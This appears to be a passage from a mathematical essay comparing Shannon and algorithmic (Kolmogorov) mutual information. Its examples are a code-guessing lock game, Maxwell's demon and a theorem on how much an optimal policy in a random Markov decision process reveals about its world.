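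The missing 1,000 bits are in the distribution, which has to specify the code. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, object that putting all the probability on one complex state amounts to assuming that somebody knows the state, without accounting for where that knowledge is held. They argue that using the knowledge requires storing it in something physical, such as a brain. An agent that opens the lock from memory therefore has to store 1,000 bits physically.

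### A counterexample to the obvious conjecture

One might hope to get a single-run version of the Touchette–Lloyd theorem by replacing each entropy with a complexity. Write y for the final state. The reduction is then K(x) − K(y), and an action counts as blind if it shares almost no algorithmic information with x. The conjecture would be

K(x) − K(y) ≤ (largest blind reduction) + I(x:a).

A commenter in an online discussion of the theorem sketched a counterexample. The system has one special state x′ and one special action a′. If they occur together, the system moves to some simple state s, and otherwise it stays as it is. The commenter had trouble with the details, but they are easy to fill in. Let x′ be the result of 1,000 coin tosses, let a′ be its first 100 digits, and let s be 1,000 zeros. Count an action as blind if it shares fewer than 50 bits with the state. The only pair that changes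 the state shares 100 bits, so no blind action changes anything and the largest blind reduction is zero. The special pair lowers the complexity by nearly 1,000 bits, but the conjecture would allow at most 100.

The other 900 bits came from the dynamics. Any program for this system has to contain x′, and anyone who has the program can find x′ by trying state-action pairs until one changes something. The conjecture includes the information that the action and the state share, but leaves out the information that either shares with the dynamics.

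Ebtekar and Hutter prove an exact balance for reversible systems, in which no two states ever lead to the same one. If f is the rule that takes each state to the next, then

K(x) − K(f(x)) = I(x:f) − I(f(x):f),

up to a constant. A state can therefore lose only as much complexity as it shares with the rule. The system in the counterexample is not reversible, since a′ sends both x′ and s to s, but it would be if a′ swapped them. In that version the state x′ can lose its 1,000 bits only because f already contains them.

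### An inequality for one run

The remedy is to give every program the dynamics f as free input, just as Grünwald and Vitányi do with the distribution P. Assume that f is computable and deterministic and that the system has finitely many states. Let N(a,y) be the number of starting states that action a sends to y. Then

K(x|f) − K(y|f) ≤ I(x:a|f) + log N(a,y) + O(1).

To prove this, imagine describing x to someone who already has f and a shortest program for a. The description starts with a shortest program for y, which takes K(y|f) bits. The recipient now runs f on every possible starting state with action a and lists the states that end in y. Since x is on this list, its position identifies it, and the position takes log N(a,y) bits, rounded up. Writing a\* for the shortest program for a when f is given, we have

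K(x|a\*,f) ≤ K(y|f) + log N(a,y) + O(1).

Without a, describing x takes K(x|f) bits. The saving K(x|f) − K(x|a\*,f) is the conditional mutual information I(x:a|f), so subtracting both sides from K(x|f) and rearranging gives the inequality. The recipient follows the same instructions for every system, so the constant does not depend on f.

In the game, an action sends at most two starting strings to the same output, so the logarithm of that number is at most 1 bit, the same as the blind baseline over many runs. The two values agree in every deterministic system. A blind controller that always takes action a can reduce entropy only by merging starting states. The reduction is greatest when the system is equally likely to start in any member of the largest group that a merges, and it then equals the logarithm of the group's size.

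For a string of 1,000 coin tosses and an output of zeros, the inequality gives at least 999 bits of shared information, minus the constant. In the counterexample, the state x′ has a very short description given f, so the complexity hardly falls and the inequality holds trivially.

The inequality can also cover random dynamics if the observer treats the noise as one more input and takes it as given, along with f. In the harsher game, where a wrong guess produces a random string other than zeros, only a correct guess leads to zeros, so N(a,y) is 1 and a single success certifies the full 1,000 bits, up to the constant.

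The result of a single run can vary greatly, as when a player sees 999 digits and guesses the last one. If the guess is right, the observer can certify 999 bits. If it is wrong, the output is x itself, its complexity has not fallen, and the observer can certify nothing from the inequality. Recording the action helps here, as it did over many runs. The proof still works with K(y|a\*,f) in place of K(y|f), and this term is close to zero after the wrong guess because the output differs from the player's entry in only one digit. The observer can then certify about 1,000 bits from the failed run as well.

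To apply the inequality, an observer needs to know that K(x|f) is large, and no algorithm can establish this for a given string. Someone who finds a lock and has no idea how its maker chose the code therefore cannot certify anything. A tester who chooses the code by tossing coins can, because fewer than one string in a million has a program shorter than 980 bits. With that level of confidence, the tester can certify 979 bits, less the constant, from one success. The probability comes only from the tester's coins, so the tester needs no distribution for the agent's actions.

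Conditioning on f also makes the result depend on where the observer draws the line between the state and the rules. The lock with the fixed code is an example. If the code is part of the state, f is a short rule that applies to any such lock, and the agent's action shares 1,000 bits with the state. If the code is part of f, anyone given f already has the code, so I(x:a|f) is about zero. The agent knows just as much in this case, but its 1,000 bits now appear in I(a:f), the information its action shares with the rules.

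### Luck and knowledge

The algorithmic measure depends only on the two strings, x and a, and not on how the player arrived at a. A player who tosses a coin for every digit and happens to produce x therefore shares as many bits with x as a player who read x and copied it. Over many runs Shannon's measure separates these players, since I(X;A) is zero for the coin-tosser, however well a particular run turns out.

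An observer who sees only a single run can still ask how likely such luck was. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026; first printed in 1984) describes I(x:y) as a "deficiency of independence". The larger it is, the less plausible it is that x and y arose independently.

Suppose x comes from a distribution P and a comes independently from a distribution Q, both computable. The two-part code that links complexity to entropy gives K(x) ≤ K(P) + log 1/P(x) + O(1), or equivalently

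P(x) ≤ 2^(K(P) + O(1)) · 2^(−K(x)).

The same holds for a and Q. Now multiply the two bounds together and multiply both sides by 2^I(x:a). Since I(x:a) = K(x) + K(a) − K(x,a), the separate complexities cancel, which leaves

P(x) Q(a) 2^I(x:a) ≤ 2^(K(P) + K(Q) + O(1)) · 2^(−K(x,a)).

When we sum this inequality over all pairs, the left side becomes the average of 2^I(x:a). On the right, the terms 2^(−K(x,a)) add up to at most 1, because shortest programs form a prefix code and Kraft's inequality sets this limit for every prefix code. The average of 2^I(x:a) is therefore at most 2^(K(P) + K(Q) + O(1)).

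A quantity that is never negative can exceed t times its average with probability at most 1/t, which is Markov's inequality. It follows that

Pr[I(x:a) ≥ k] ≤ 2^(−k + K(P) + K(Q) + O(1)).

For simple distributions, the chance of an accidental match of k bits is thus at most about 2^−k. The distribution of 1,000 fair coin tosses takes only around 17 bits plus a constant to describe, and only the constant remains if the programs receive the length as input. An accidental match of 100 bits would then have a probability of at most 2^−100, up to a constant factor.

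The agent with the memorised code shows why the terms K(P) and K(Q) are necessary. Its distribution Q puts all the probability on one action, and the agent matches the code every day without looking. This is consistent with the bound because a description of Q must include the code, so K(Q) is at least as large as the match.

Levin's own result, which limits what random processing can gain by luck, is stronger because only one of the two strings has to be random. The other can be any fixed code. He compares processing a string that holds no information about the code to torturing a witness who knows nothing about the crime. Levin also stated conservation laws of this kind for infinite sequences in 1974, without proofs. *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (Vereshchagin, 2019) gives the first published proof of the one for random processing.

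These bounds assume that the observer did not pick the run for its outcome. Anyone who selects the best of M runs has to subtract log M bits from the match before judging how surprising it is. For example, if a million players each guess once at a lock with 20 binary digits, there is a better than even chance that at least one of them opens it. The correction for selecting that player is about 20 bits, which is the whole match, so the success needs no further explanation.

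### From a match to a cause

If independent strings rarely match by accident, a large match suggests that the strings were not independent. This idea underlies Janzing and Schölkopf's postulate that a substantial match requires a causal link. They derive the postulate from a model in which a short program computes each object from its direct causes and its own additional input, and these additional inputs share no information.

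A match between two strings does not show whether one influenced the other or both have a common cause. Janzing and Schölkopf mention two machines that emit the same string because the same engineer designed both. The lock with the fixed code and the agent may likewise have a common cause far in the past.

An observer can learn more from a third object. The model implies that once an object's direct causes are given, it shares no further information with anything except its own effects. Suppose a slip of paper shows the first 500 digits of a code, and the observer thinks the slip was the agent's only source. Given the slip, the code and the agent's action should share almost no further information. If the agent types all 1,000 digits correctly, the other 500 shared bits point to another source.

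Whether a match is suspicious also depends on what the observer takes for granted. The genomes of two unrelated people share a great deal of information because both people are human. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore propose measuring the information the two genomes share given a description of the typical human genome. Any substantial shared information beyond that description would suggest a closer relationship. Conditioning on f likewise removes whatever an agent and a system have in common only because of the rules.

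### Maxwell's demon

Physicists also ask what a controller can achieve in a single case. Maxwell's demon can use what it learns about a gas to extract work, seemingly in violation of the second law of thermodynamics. The usual reply relies on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing a bit of memory releases at least a certain amount of heat. The demon can put off erasing while it has blank memory, but to go on indefinitely it has to erase its old records.

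This reply usually concerns averages over many demons, but an individual demon can plan using what it has just seen. Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, therefore measured the disorder of a single definite state by the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. The demon's physical entropy is the sum of H, the Shannon entropy of what it does not know about the system, and K, the complexity of its record of what it does know. A measurement lowers H and raises K, on average by the same amount. A demon that reads 1,000 random digits typically goes from H = 1,000 and K near zero to H = 0 and K near 1,000.

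The balance holds only on average, so individual outcomes can favour the demon. If all 1,000 digits are zero, H still falls by 1,000 bits, but the record is very short and takes little work to erase. In *Algorithmic randomness, physical entropy, measurements, and the Demon of Choice*, Zurek considers a demon that tries to exploit this by completing only the lucky rounds and undoing its measurement in all the others.

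His example is a box with a single molecule and a movable partition. If the partition is an eighth of the way along, a molecule in the small compartment can push it to the far end and do 3 units of work, where one unit is the work needed to erase one bit. Erasing the record takes 1 unit, so the demon gains 2. In seven rounds out of eight, the molecule is in the large compartment and does only 0.19 units of work, so the demon loses 0.81. On average, it loses 0.46 units per round.

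The demon would gain net work if it could undo the measurement in the bad rounds without expending any. It can do this while the partition is in place, but then its memory is blank and the molecule is still on the wrong side, so it measures again, gets the same result and repeats this forever. If it removes the partition first, the molecule spreads through the box and the record is no longer correlated with the molecule's position. The demon then can't undo the measurement and can clear its memory only by erasing the record.

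The demon could also save up its records and compress them before erasing them. A long list in which one entry in eight is a success compresses to 0.54 bits per entry. The average work gained per round is also 0.54 units, so the demon breaks even at best. It needs a record of which rounds were lucky to select them, and erasing that record takes, on average, at least as much work as the demon gains.

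Ebtekar and Hutter do without the term H and apply complexity to the demon and the system together. In the simplest case, the demon starts with a blank memory, written 0, next to a system in state x. It copies x into its memory and then uses the copy to clear the system:

(0, x) → (x, x) → (x, 0).

The complexity of the whole remains K(x), up to a constant, at every step. To start again, the demon would also have to clear its memory, going from (x, 0) to (0, 0). A rule that did this for every x would merge many states into one, which is impossible under reversible laws. A rule for one particular x would have to contain x, as in the counterexample.

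For a demon that makes only a partial measurement m(x) and leaves the system in state y, they show that, with high probability,

K(x) − K(y) ≤ I(m(x):x),

up to a small error. The system loses at most as much complexity as the demon measured. This has the same form as the inequality for one run, without the term log N, because reversible dynamics merge no states. Their result allows for randomness but requires simple dynamics, while the inequality for one run allows dynamics of any complexity as long as every program receives them for free.

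The two approaches to the demon differ in how much they depend on an observer. Zurek's entropy changes with what the demon has measured, which Ebtekar and Hutter regard as a loss of objectivity. They also give an example in which the Shannon average matches no actual case, where a robot tosses a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. Shannon entropy implies that the robot can do about half a battery's worth of work, but it can do either a full battery's worth or none, depending on the complexity of the battery's actual state.

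The additive constant also matters much less in thermodynamics than in the game. One bit corresponds to about 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that even if translating between two computers took a 12-gigabyte program, the two would agree on the entropy of every physical system to within 10^−12 joules per kelvin. This difference is negligible for a macroscopic quantity of gas, but the same program is about a hundred million times as long as the game's 1,000-digit code.

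## The best policy in a world drawn at random

In the hidden-string game, the rules are known and the state is uncertain. Harwood and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the agent always sees which state it is in and an observer tries to infer the rules of the agent's world from its choices.

Suppose a mouse lives in a barn with two rooms, a pantry and a cellar. Each room has a red door and a blue door. Each door leads to the pantry with some fixed probability and otherwise to the cellar. The mouse goes through one door each night and finds cheese whenever it ends up in the pantry. Four probabilities, one for each door, describe this barn completely.

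The barn is a small example of a controlled Markov process, a world in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and at least two states must have different rewards. With n states and m actions there are mⁿ deterministic policies, so the mouse has four.

The observer knows the reward function, considers all possible tables of transition probabilities equally likely, and then learns which policy earns the most reward. If X is the table and Π is the best policy, the theorem is

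I(X;Π) = n log m.

This gives 2 bits for the mouse, and 200 bits for a world with 100 states and four actions. The number does not depend on which states have high rewards.

### Two rooms and two doors

Suppose the doors lead to the pantry with these probabilities:

| The mouse starts in | Red door | Blue door |
|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Cellar | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Let a be the probability that the mouse's chosen door in the pantry leads back to the pantry, and b the probability that its chosen door in the cellar leads there. Over many nights, the mouse must leave the pantry as often as it enters it. If it spends a share s of its nights there, then s(1 − a) = (1 − s)b, which gives

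s = b / (1 − a + b).

This share grows with both a and b, so the best policy is to take, in each room, the door more likely to lead to the pantry. Here that means red in the pantry and blue in the cellar, and the mouse finds cheese on two nights out of three. With the other policies, it finds cheese on 50%, 40% and 25% of nights.

An observer who learns this policy can infer that red beats blue in the pantry and that blue beats red in the cellar. Each comparison rules out half of the possible barns, so together they provide 2 bits. The observer does not learn how large the differences are. The observer's best estimate for each door the mouse uses rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the estimate for each of the other doors falls to 1/3.

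The observer needs to know where the cheese is. If the cheese were equally likely to be in either room, the same policy could mean either that both comparisons hold or that both are reversed, and the observer would learn only 1 bit.

The theorem also applies only to what the mouse's choices reveal. Someone who followed the mouse would see where the doors lead and could estimate the probabilities by counting, at least for the doors the mouse uses.

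In larger worlds, we can no longer find the best policy by comparing the doors in each room separately. If a third room had doors that led mostly to the cellar or to an attic, the better door would depend on how easily the mouse could reach the pantry from each of those places. A choice in one room then reveals something about the doors in other rooms, but the total information is still n log m.

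### Why almost every world has one best policy

The proof first has to rule out ties between policies. Two policies tie, for example, when both doors in the cellar are equally likely to lead to the pantry. If we plot the two probabilities as a point in a square, these ties lie on the diagonal, which has no area. The same must hold for every pair of policies in every such world.

The difference between two policies' rewards is a real analytic function of the numbers in the table, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Mityagin (2015) proved in *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* that such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.

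An appendix to *The probability of entanglement* (2007) gives another short proof that the zeros have no volume. If the function is non-zero somewhere, then at each point at least one of its derivatives, of some order, is non-zero. Otherwise the power series would make the function zero in a whole neighbourhood, and therefore everywhere. We can rotate the axes so that the non-zero derivative is taken along one of them. On lines in that direction, the function has only isolated zeros near the point, like the roots of a polynomial. Isolated points have no length, so the zeros on all these parallel lines together have no volume.

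We still have to show that the difference is not zero everywhere, and one table in which the two policies earn different rewards is enough. To build one, we pick a state where the policies choose different actions. We make the first policy's action there almost always lead to the state with the highest reward, and make every other action, in this state and all others, lead to all states with equal probability. The first policy then earns more. Since there are finitely many pairs of policies, the set of tables in which any pair ties also has zero volume.

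The argument works for the usual ways of adding up reward over time:

- With a finite horizon, the agent's total is the expected reward over T steps. This total is a polynomial in the entries of the table.
- With discounting, a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as its face value, for some γ between 0 and 1. The infinite sum is a geometric series of matrices, which equals a ratio of polynomials whose denominator is never zero.
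- With time-averaged reward, only the long-run share of time in each state matters. These shares are also ratios of polynomials, like the formula for the mouse. Harwood and colleagues leave out tables that contain a zero, so that the shares do not depend on where the agent starts. Those tables have no volume either.

The finite case has one exception, which occurs when only one step counts and the agent never starts in certain states. Its choices in those states cannot affect the reward, so many policies tie in every world. For example, if a mouse always starts in the pantry and has one night to find cheese, any plan for the cellar is equally good. The mouse's policy then reveals only 1 bit about the barn, unless the mouse uses knowledge of the barn to choose its door in the cellar. The exception does not apply with two or more steps, because the first step can take the agent to any state.

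### Why every policy has an equal share

Suppose someone swaps the colours of the two doors in the cellar. If the best policy was to choose red in the pantry and blue in the cellar, the best policy is now to choose red in both rooms, and it earns as much as the old one did. The swap turns every barn in which the first policy is best into a barn in which the second is best, and repeating it turns the barn back. It only exchanges two numbers in the table, so it does not change volumes. The two policies are therefore best in equal volumes of possible barns.

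The same method works for any two policies. In each state where they choose different actions, we swap the table's entries for those two actions. Each of the mⁿ policies is therefore best in the same volume of worlds.

This step requires that actions affect the reward only through the states they lead to. If the mouse disliked red doors, repainting the doors would change its reward. Policies that use blue doors would be best in more than an equal share of barns, so learning the policy would provide fewer than 2 bits on average.

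Grouping tables by their best policy divides the space of tables, with volume V, into mⁿ cells of equal volume. Learning the policy tells the observer which cell contains the world, so the uncertainty falls from log V to log(V/mⁿ), a difference of n log m. Every policy provides the same number of bits, so the mutual information is the exact amount each policy reveals as well as the average.

### A finite number from an infinite table

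The 2 bits are a tiny part of the information about the barn. Writing down its four probabilities to three decimal places takes about 40 bits, and each further decimal place adds 13. *Dealing with infinite entropy* compares this to guessing a real number between 0 and 1 with yes/no questions. The 2 bits from the mouse's policy correspond to two answers, each of which can halve the remaining interval, but no finite number of answers is enough to identify the number.

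The gap grows with the size of the world. A table for 100 states and four actions contains 39,600 independent probabilities, while the best policy provides only 200 bits, or about one bit for every 198 probabilities. This gap helps anyone building an agent that learns. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) proposes that a designer choose a "learning target" that contains only a modest number of bits about the environment, and a policy can serve as that target.

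Harwood and colleagues measure the observer's uncertainty by differential entropy, which replaces the sum in Shannon's formula with an integral. The differential entropy of the barn's four unknown probabilities is 0 bits, even though no finite number of bits can specify them, and it falls to −2 bits after the observer learns the policy. Both values rise by about 26.6 bits if we write the probabilities as percentages. Lecture notes from TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago, explain that ordinary entropy grows without limit as we divide a continuous range into ever smaller intervals, so it does not approach differential entropy.

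None of this affects the theorem, which uses only the difference between two differential entropies. The change of units adds the same amount to both, and so does the infinite part, so they cancel. One can also avoid differential entropy by calculating the mutual information from the other side:

I(X;Π) = H(Π) − H(Π|X) = H(Π).

There are finitely many policies, so the policy's entropy is ordinary discrete entropy. The second term is zero because the table determines the best policy, except when there are ties.

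### How the answer depends on the prior

The formula I(X;Π) = H(Π) holds for every prior that has a probability density over tables. The number of bits therefore equals the observer's uncertainty about which policy is best. It is at most n log m, and it reaches that value only if the observer considers all policies equally likely to be best.

A uniform prior satisfies this condition, but Harwood and colleagues show in an appendix that any prior will do if relabelling the actions leaves it unchanged. This removes the common objection that uniform priors depend on how one describes the unknown quantity. For example, a uniform distribution over probabilities is not uniform over odds. An observer who started with a uniform distribution over some bounded range of odds would have different beliefs about the barn, but would still learn 2 bits from the policy.

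The relabelling has to work separately in each state. Suppose the observer knows that the same colour is better in every room but does not know which colour it is. Exchanging red and blue throughout the barn leaves this prior unchanged, but exchanging them in a single room does not. Only two policies can now be best, and learning which one provides 1 bit, however many rooms there are. With m actions, it provides log m bits. The mouse that always chews through the yellow box is an example, since the observer can predict what it will do everywhere else from its choice in one place.

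Many realistic priors lie between these extremes. Suppose the builder of the two-room barn picked a better colour at random but made an exception in each room with probability 10%. The observer then learns 1.68 bits in total, 1 bit from the choice in the first room and only 0.68 from the choice in the second, because the observer could already guess the second fairly well from the first.

The prior must also make ties improbable. Suppose each door always leads to one fixed room, which the builder chose by tossing a coin. Repainting the doors in one room leaves this prior unchanged, but both doors lead to the same place in half of all rooms. A mouse that takes the door to the pantry when only one leads there, and otherwise tosses a coin, reveals only half a bit per room. Mazes and board games are deterministic in this way, and the uniform prior gives such worlds probability zero.

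### What a typical random world is like

The uniform prior represents ignorance, but it has strong implications for large worlds. Chafaï (2007), in *The Dirichlet Markov Ensemble*, worked out the distribution of a single entry in a random table of this kind. With n states, each transition probability averages 1/n and rarely exceeds it by much. In a barn with 100 rooms, the probability that a given door leads to a given room averages 1% and exceeds 10% in only about three cases out of 100,000. An observer with this prior is therefore almost certain that no door leads reliably to any one room.

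In such a world, the starting state also soon stops having much effect. In a Markov chain, the influence of the starting state is eventually multiplied at each step by roughly the size of the transition matrix's second-largest eigenvalue. Bordenave, Caputo and Chafaï (2008) proved in *Circular Law Theorem for Random Markov Matrices* that for large random tables of this kind with n states, this is at most about 2/√n. With 10,000 rooms that is 0.02, so under a fixed policy, the room the mouse is in tonight has almost no effect on where it will be two nights from now. Planning several steps ahead would hardly help in such a barn, although it is essential for many real tasks.

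The best policy therefore gains very little from its many bits. Suppose the barn has 100 rooms with two doors each, the mouse is equally likely to start in any room, and only the next night counts. The best policy provides 100 bits about the barn, and a mouse that follows it finds the cheese on about 1.5% of nights. A mouse that always takes the red door finds it on about 1% of nights, and its policy provides no information about the barn.

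The theorem covers only policies that are exactly optimal. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a policy must contain if its reward comes within some margin δ of the best. In the barn with 100 rooms, a margin of one percentage point reduces that amount to almost zero, because taking the red door every time nearly always comes that close. Less information is lost in the two-room barn, where a mouse that tosses a coin whenever the two doors differ by less than 0.1, and otherwise chooses correctly, still provides 1.62 of the 2 bits.

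### Agents outside the theorem

The theorem assumes a deterministic agent without memory that sees the full state. Determinism is the least important of these restrictions if the agent is exactly optimal. With discounted or time-averaged reward, an agent that sometimes picks a worse action earns less, so in almost every world the best policy does not randomise. Randomness matters for agents that are only nearly optimal. Santiago Cifuentes shows in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) that when an agent can pursue many goals, an observer can approximately reconstruct the world even from a randomised policy, provided the policy is capable enough.

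An agent that cannot see the full state has fewer policies to choose from. A mouse that cannot tell the pantry from the cellar in the dark can only always take red doors or always take blue doors, so its best policy provides 1 bit instead of 2. More generally, if a memoryless agent can distinguish only k situations, its policy provides at most k log m bits.

Memory makes the biggest difference. A mouse with a good memory could start knowing nothing about the barn, try every door many times, and then mostly use the doors that worked best while testing the others less and less often. In any barn without zero probabilities, its long-run average reward would equal that of the best memoryless policy. But the mouse follows the same rule in every barn, so the rule contains no information about the barn. Everything the mouse has learned is in its memory, which the theorem does not count. With discounted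 reward, the mouse cannot match the best policy this way, because it never makes up the reward it loses through early mistakes.

A memoryless agent also cannot track how much time is left. Near a deadline, a small reward close by may be a better choice than a larger one further away. The finite-horizon result concerns the best policy among those that always choose the same action in the same state, and an agent with a clock can sometimes do better.

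Harwood and colleagues describe n log m as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimal behaviour requires. Since computing a policy from an agent program cannot add shared information, the program must also share at least n log m bits with the world. But a list with one action for each state already satisfies this bound. The mouse could store only "pantry: red, cellar: blue" and behave perfectly, but it could not predict how often either door leads to the pantry. If someone moved the cheese, the list would be useless unless the mouse knew how to reverse it.

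All these results concern an observer with a prior over many possible worlds. Harwood and colleagues revised and retitled their paper in July 2026, and the new version still lists a theorem for algorithmic mutual information as future work.

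## The best policy in one particular world

An observer who already has the complete table of transition probabilities for a barn learns nothing more about the barn by watching its mouse. With only one possible world and one best policy, the entropies of the world and the policy are both zero, and so is their Shannon mutual information. Algorithmic mutual information is still meaningful because it applies to two particular objects. Here it measures how many bits someone describing the table would save by knowing the best policy.

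### From the table to the policy

Let T be the table, and assume it has only one best policy, π. The entries of T are fractions, so T can be written down in full, unlike most tables of real numbers. The reward rule is the same in every barn. There is cheese in the last room, and cheese tomorrow is worth 99% as much as cheese tonight.

A single program can compute π from any such table. It goes through all mⁿ policies, works out the discounted reward of each as an exact fraction, and prints the policy with the largest. With 1,000 rooms and four doors in each, this would take far longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity counts only the length of a program, not its running time. K(π|T) is therefore at most a constant. So is K(π|T\*), where T\* is the shortest program for T, because running T\* produces T. Hence

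I(T:π) = K(π) − K(π|T\*) + O(1) = K(π) + O(1).

Apart from the constant, all the information in the policy is information about the world. The complexity of one particular policy replaces the entropy of a random one in Shannon's version, I(X;Π) = H(Π). If the reward rule is complicated, the program that computes the policy from the world has to contain it, and the shared information can fall below K(π) by up to the length of the rule.

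The argument fails if policies tie for best. If all four doors in each room led to the same place, every policy would be equally good. A mouse that chose its doors by tossing coins would then have a policy of about 2,000 bits that reveals nothing about the barn and that no program could compute from the table.

### A random barn and a corridor

Two barns each have 1,000 rooms, with four doors per room. A policy is a list of 1,000 choices at 2 bits each, so there are 2^2000 policies.

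The builder of the first barn picks its table at random from all those whose entries are whole numbers of millionths. Swapping the entries for two doors turns one such table into another, so by the swapping argument of Harwood and colleagues, each policy is the only best one in the same number of tables. As with strings of coin flips, there are few short programs, so fewer than 2^(2000−k) policies have a complexity below 2,000 − k bits. These make up less than 2^−k of all policies, so they are best in less than 2^−k of the barns without ties. For example, fewer than one in a million of those barns has a best policy with a complexity below 1,980 bits.

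The complexity also cannot be much above 2,000 bits, since a program can contain the list and needs about 17 more bits for the number of rooms, plus a constant. So in a typical random barn, the best policy shares close to 2,000 bits with the table.

The second barn is a corridor with cheese at the right-hand end. Each room's doors lead one room to the right, one room to the left, two rooms to the left, and back to the first room, where the mouse starts. A mouse that steps right from the last room stays there. The best policy is to step right in every room. The program "right, a thousand times" takes about 17 bits plus a constant, so the policy shares only that much information with the corridor.

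Making the corridor longer adds little to the description of the policy, which grows from 17 bits to 29 with a million rooms. The best policy for a typical random barn of that size takes about two million bits to describe.

The complexity of the best policy depends on how the doors are labelled. Suppose someone randomly shuffles the four labels in each room of the corridor. The rooms are still in a row and the mouse still has to go right, but the label of the correct door now varies irregularly from room to room. The best policy, written as a list of labels, again has a complexity of about 2,000 bits. Each room has 24 possible arrangements of labels, so the shuffle put about 4,585 bits into the table, and the policy reveals about 2,000 of them.

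### Why Shannon's measure gives 2,000 bits for both

Under a uniform prior, the n log m theorem gives 2,000 bits whichever policy turns out to be best. The observer starts by giving each policy a probability of 2^−2000, so "always right" is as improbable as any particular irregular list. Even after learning that right is best in the first 999 rooms, the observer still gives it only a one in four chance of being best in the last.

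The same is true of every prior that meets the theorem's condition that relabelling the actions in any state leaves the prior unchanged. An observer with such a prior considers the corridor exactly as probable as each of its shuffled versions. To this observer, it is a coincidence that the same label marks the best door in every room, so the best door's label in one room gives no reason to expect the same label in the next.

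Even a slight suspicion that the world is regular changes this. Suppose an observer gives a 1% probability to the same door being best in every room, split equally among the four doors, and spreads the other 99% evenly over all policies. "Always right" then has a probability of just over 1/400, so learning that it is the best policy provides only 8.6 bits. After seeing ten rooms in which right is best, this observer is 99.96% sure that right is best in every room. Learning that an irregular policy is best still provides slightly more than 2,000 bits.

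The change lowers I(X;Π) only from 2,000 bits to about 1,980, because I(X;Π) is an average over all the worlds the observer considers possible. We have to compare the algorithmic measure with log 1/P(π), the number of bits the observer gets from one particular policy.

The 1% hypothesis covers only one kind of regularity. A more general prior gives each table T a weight of 2^−K(T), so that worlds with short descriptions count for more. These weights sum to at most 1, and scaling them to sum to exactly 1 changes log 1/P(π) only by a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi call this kind of distribution a rigorous form of Occam's razor.

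P(π) is the total weight this prior gives to all tables in which π is the best policy. With this prior, log 1/P(π) equals K(π) up to a constant.

- It cannot be much smaller than 2^−K(π), because every policy is best in some barn that is easy to describe once the policy is known. In one such barn, the door that π chooses leads to the cheese half the time and otherwise to a random room, and every other door always leads to a random room. Describing this barn takes K(π) bits plus a constant.
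- It cannot be much larger either. A program can approximate P from below by running all possible programs and adding the weight of each table as it appears. Grünwald and Vitányi give a theorem that no distribution of this kind exceeds 2^−K by more than a constant factor.

An observer with a simplicity prior therefore learns roughly 2,000 bits from the policy in a typical random barn and roughly 17 bits from the policy in the corridor, plus or minus the constant. If the observer already knows the number of rooms, as the observer in the n log m theorem does, it no longer learns those 17 bits from the policy.

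### Which number to use

Kolmogorov defended his definition by arguing that it applies to individual objects. In a passage that Grünwald and Vitányi quote, he accepts that probability suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams but doubts that it suits a novel. A world that exists only once is more like the novel, because nobody drew it from a known distribution. The 2,000 bits that the uniform prior assigns to the corridor reflect the observer's lack of expectations more than any property of corridors.

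Shannon's number also has the advantages of being exact, easy to calculate and applicable to small worlds. For the barn with two rooms and two doors it is 2 bits, whereas the algorithmic value is a small number plus an unknown constant. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote Kolmogorov's guess from 1965 that reasonable choices of computer would give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. He thought this was good enough for the text of *War and Peace*. A difference of a few hundred bits is also small enough for us to tell the random barn from the corridor, but it would be too large for a world with 100 states and four actions, where the quantity being measured is only 200 bits.

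No one can compute K(π) either. If the best doors followed the binary digits of √2, two digits per room, a file compressor would probably not shorten the list of doors, even though the list's complexity would be only about 17 bits plus a constant.

Still, the difficulty is smaller here than it usually is for mutual information, because K(π) is the only complexity left to estimate. The length of a compressed file of the policy is an upper bound on K(π), up to a constant. If the corridor policy compresses to 150 bits, it shares at most about 150 bits with the table. A lower bound requires knowing how the world arose, for example that a tester built the barn by tossing coins.

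### Is the choice of computer a hidden prior?

The algorithmic value depends on the choice of universal computer. Any universal computer can be modified so that the one-digit program 0 prints the best policy of one particular random barn and every other program has to start with a 1. The new computer is still universal, and all other complexities rise by at most one bit, but the complexity of the chosen barn's best policy falls from 2,000 bits to one.

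Since the weights 2^−K form a prior, choosing a computer amounts to choosing which worlds get the most weight. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) raises this objection to Solomonoff's method of prediction, which is based on such weights. After seeing ten zeros, we would like the method to predict another zero because "all zeros" has a shorter program than "ten zeros, then ones". It does on computers that seem natural to us, but on what Neth calls a "gruesome" computer, the second program is shorter and the method predicts a one.

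The usual reply is that the priors of different computers converge as data accumulate. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that the choice of computer matters only for short sequences, and that one can make any sequence long by putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of it. In the case of the barn, this would mean measuring the complexity of a policy given a library of that knowledge. The library would make gruesome computers less of a problem, but its contents are a kind of prior knowledge, so the measure would no longer be free of prior knowledge.

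Neth's main point is that this reply conflicts with the usual answer to a different complaint, that nobody can compute the prior. The usual answer is to use a computable approximation, but the approximations for different computers do not always converge, however much data there is. Someone who estimates complexities with a compressor therefore cannot rely on convergence to correct a poor choice.

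Several researchers have looked for a way to single out a natural computer:

- One could admit only computers for which a short translator exists on some reference machine. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), objects that this only moves the choice to the reference machine.
- Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, lets computers emulate one another at random, on the idea that unnatural ones should be hard to emulate and so come up rarely. He proves that this process has no stationary distribution on the set of all computers, and argues that every other attempt to remove the constants must fail too.
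- One could also average over all universal computers. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that every prior obtained in this way is also the prior of some single universal computer. Whoever does the averaging still has to choose how much weight each computer gets.

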